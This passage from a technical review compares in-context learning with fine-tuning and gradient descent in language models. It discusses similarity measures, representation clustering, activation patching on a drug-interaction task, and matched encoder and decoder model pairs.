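In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) added a better baseline: untrained networks, which can't learn from demonstrations. They examined how prompting and fine-tuning shift the output of each attention layer. Dai and colleagues had reported average similarities of 0.186 and 0.225 between the two shifts. Deutch and colleagues showed that the method of normalising the vectors inflates these scores, and that two unrelated random shifts can score 0.25. After they corrected the measure, the untrained network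 scored at least as high as the pretrained one on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the pretrained network scored higher on three of the five. They didn't retest the Kendall correlations, so those figures haven't been overturned, but they still lack an untrained baseline.

Another objection is that information flows differently in prompting and gradient descent. In prompting, a layer's computation can depend only on earlier layers, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on later ones, because the error signal travels backwards through the network. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer without signals from later layers. The corrected similarity of the layer outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on average, which is still low.

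Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the order of demonstrations affects a prompted model, whereas gradient descent on the average error over all examples ignores order. This objection is weakened by the fact that gradient descent also depends on order when it is applied to the examples one by one, as Dai and colleagues did. Their stronger evidence is that prompting and gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities in different ways. They also point out that some theoretical work shows only that one could construct a transformer whose prompting imitates gradient descent. One such construction needs key and query matrices in which over 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis. On the present evidence,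 it seems more likely to be a loose analogy than a description of what GPT-3 did.

### Comparing hidden states

Later work compares the internal states of prompted and fine-tuned models without assuming that either imitates the other. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions on 57 school and university subjects. They fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as the original model with five demonstrations. At each layer, they clustered the questions by the vector of the last token in the prompt.

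The clusters were very different despite the similar accuracy. With five demonstrations, early layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 grouped the questions by subject. The match between clusters and subjects reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with less than 0.27 for the original model without demonstrations. The fine-tuned model had fewer and less distinct clusters in these layers. In the later layers, the fine-tuned model's clusters matched the answer letters better.

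So two models can be equally accurate without having similar internal geometry. But part of the contrast may come from the input. The demonstrations gave the prompted model extra text on the subject of the question, while the fine-tuned model saw only the question. That text very likely affected the last token's representation. Also, clusters show that a layer contains information, but not that the answer depends on it.

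Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages, in which a grammar determines exactly which strings are allowed. They used the same example strings for fine-tuning and prompting, and correlated the probabilities that the two versions of each model assigned to strings. The probabilities were similar while both versions had only partly learned the language, and they diverged as the number of examples and the models' proficiency grew. This is evidence about outputs, not internals, but it suggests that two models trained on 100 examples may resemble each other more when both have learned the task poorly than they would after learning it properly.

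Other findings suggest that prompting and fine-tuning can share mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning mainly reuses or strengthens circuits (groups of connected components) already present in the pretrained model. If that is typical, a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy of it may share much of their mechanism. Prompting can even depend on fine-tuning. In experiments on small transformers with synthetic data, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found that the models could not infer from demonstrations which kind of fact to recall until fine-tuning had created internal encodings of it. These findings do not carry over to RoBERTa and GPT-3, because the two models have no pretrained circuits in common.

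### Changing the internal states

Finding out what a model's answer depends on internally requires intervening on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes one such method, activation patching, in which researchers transfer a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes.

The drug sentences suit this well. Take "A may inhibit the metabolism of B and C" and run an open model twice, asking once about A and B, where the label is mechanism, and once about B and C, where it is none. Then repeat the second run, but replace one token's vector at one layer with its counterpart from the first run. If $L$ is the log-odds of mechanism against none, the share of the difference that the patch restores is

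$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{BC}}{L_{AB} - L_{BC}}$$

With invented values of −3 for B and C, 2 for A and B, and 1 after the patch, the patch restores 0.8 of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the model represents which pair is in question. A model that only checks for "inhibit" would give both pairs the same label, so there would be no difference to restore.

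If researchers use the same open model in both prompted and fine-tuned versions, they could also patch activations from one version into the other. If a vector from the fine-tuned version restores the right label in the prompted version, then the prompted version's later layers can use an intermediate result from the fine-tuned one. That would come much closer to showing a shared mechanism than any correlation of word scores. A failure would be harder to interpret, since fine-tuning may have kept the procedure and changed only the format in which the layers pass on information.

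A large change in a layer during fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the model's answer depends on that layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures change and causal importance separately, and reports the largest changes in the later layers across all its models and tasks. It also tests components that two tasks share by freezing them while fine-tuning the model on one task, then checking performance on the other.

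*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets four conditions for claims about how an ability arises: an internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, a patch that restores it, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts when it appears. Few comparisons of two models would meet all four. The ablation and the patch are the most useful for the drug task, because they can distinguish between accounts that fit the same outputs. But two accounts may still predict the same effect for every patch tried so far, in which case researchers should report both or find a patch for which the predictions differ.

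Activations cannot be patched directly between RoBERTa and a GPT-style model because their vectors differ in length and meaning. Researchers can still run the same experiment within each model and compare the results. If changing the internal representation of which drug the verb acts on flips the label in both models, they share a mechanism at that level of description, even if the details differ.

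### Matched pairs of encoders and decoders

RoBERTa and GPT-3 differ in almost every way, so even a clear internal difference between them would have several possible causes. Ettin, a family of open models, makes it possible to separate these causes. It contains pairs of models trained on the same data, one an encoder like RoBERTa and the other a decoder, which reads from left to right like GPT-3. The table shows what differs in each possible comparison.

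| Comparison | Design and pretraining objective | Pretraining data and size | Use of the labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa and prompted GPT-3 | Different | Different | Different |
| Fine-tuned encoder and fine-tuned decoder from one pair | Different | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuned and prompted versions of one decoder | Same | Same | Different |

If the fine-tuned encoder and the fine-tuned decoder respond strongly to list markers such as "e.g." but the prompted decoder doesn't, the likely cause is how the models use the labelled examples. If only the encoder responds to the markers, the cause is more likely its ability to read in both directions or its pretraining on filling gaps in text. All the weights are available, so researchers could use activation patching to follow up any difference in word scores.

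The main drawback is that Ettin's decoders are far smaller than GPT-3. With only five demonstrations, a small decoder may label drug pairs hardly better than chance, and its attributions would then describe a model that can't do the task. An easier task with clear labels, or a larger decoder compared only with its own fine-tuned version, would avoid this problem but would move further from the original question.
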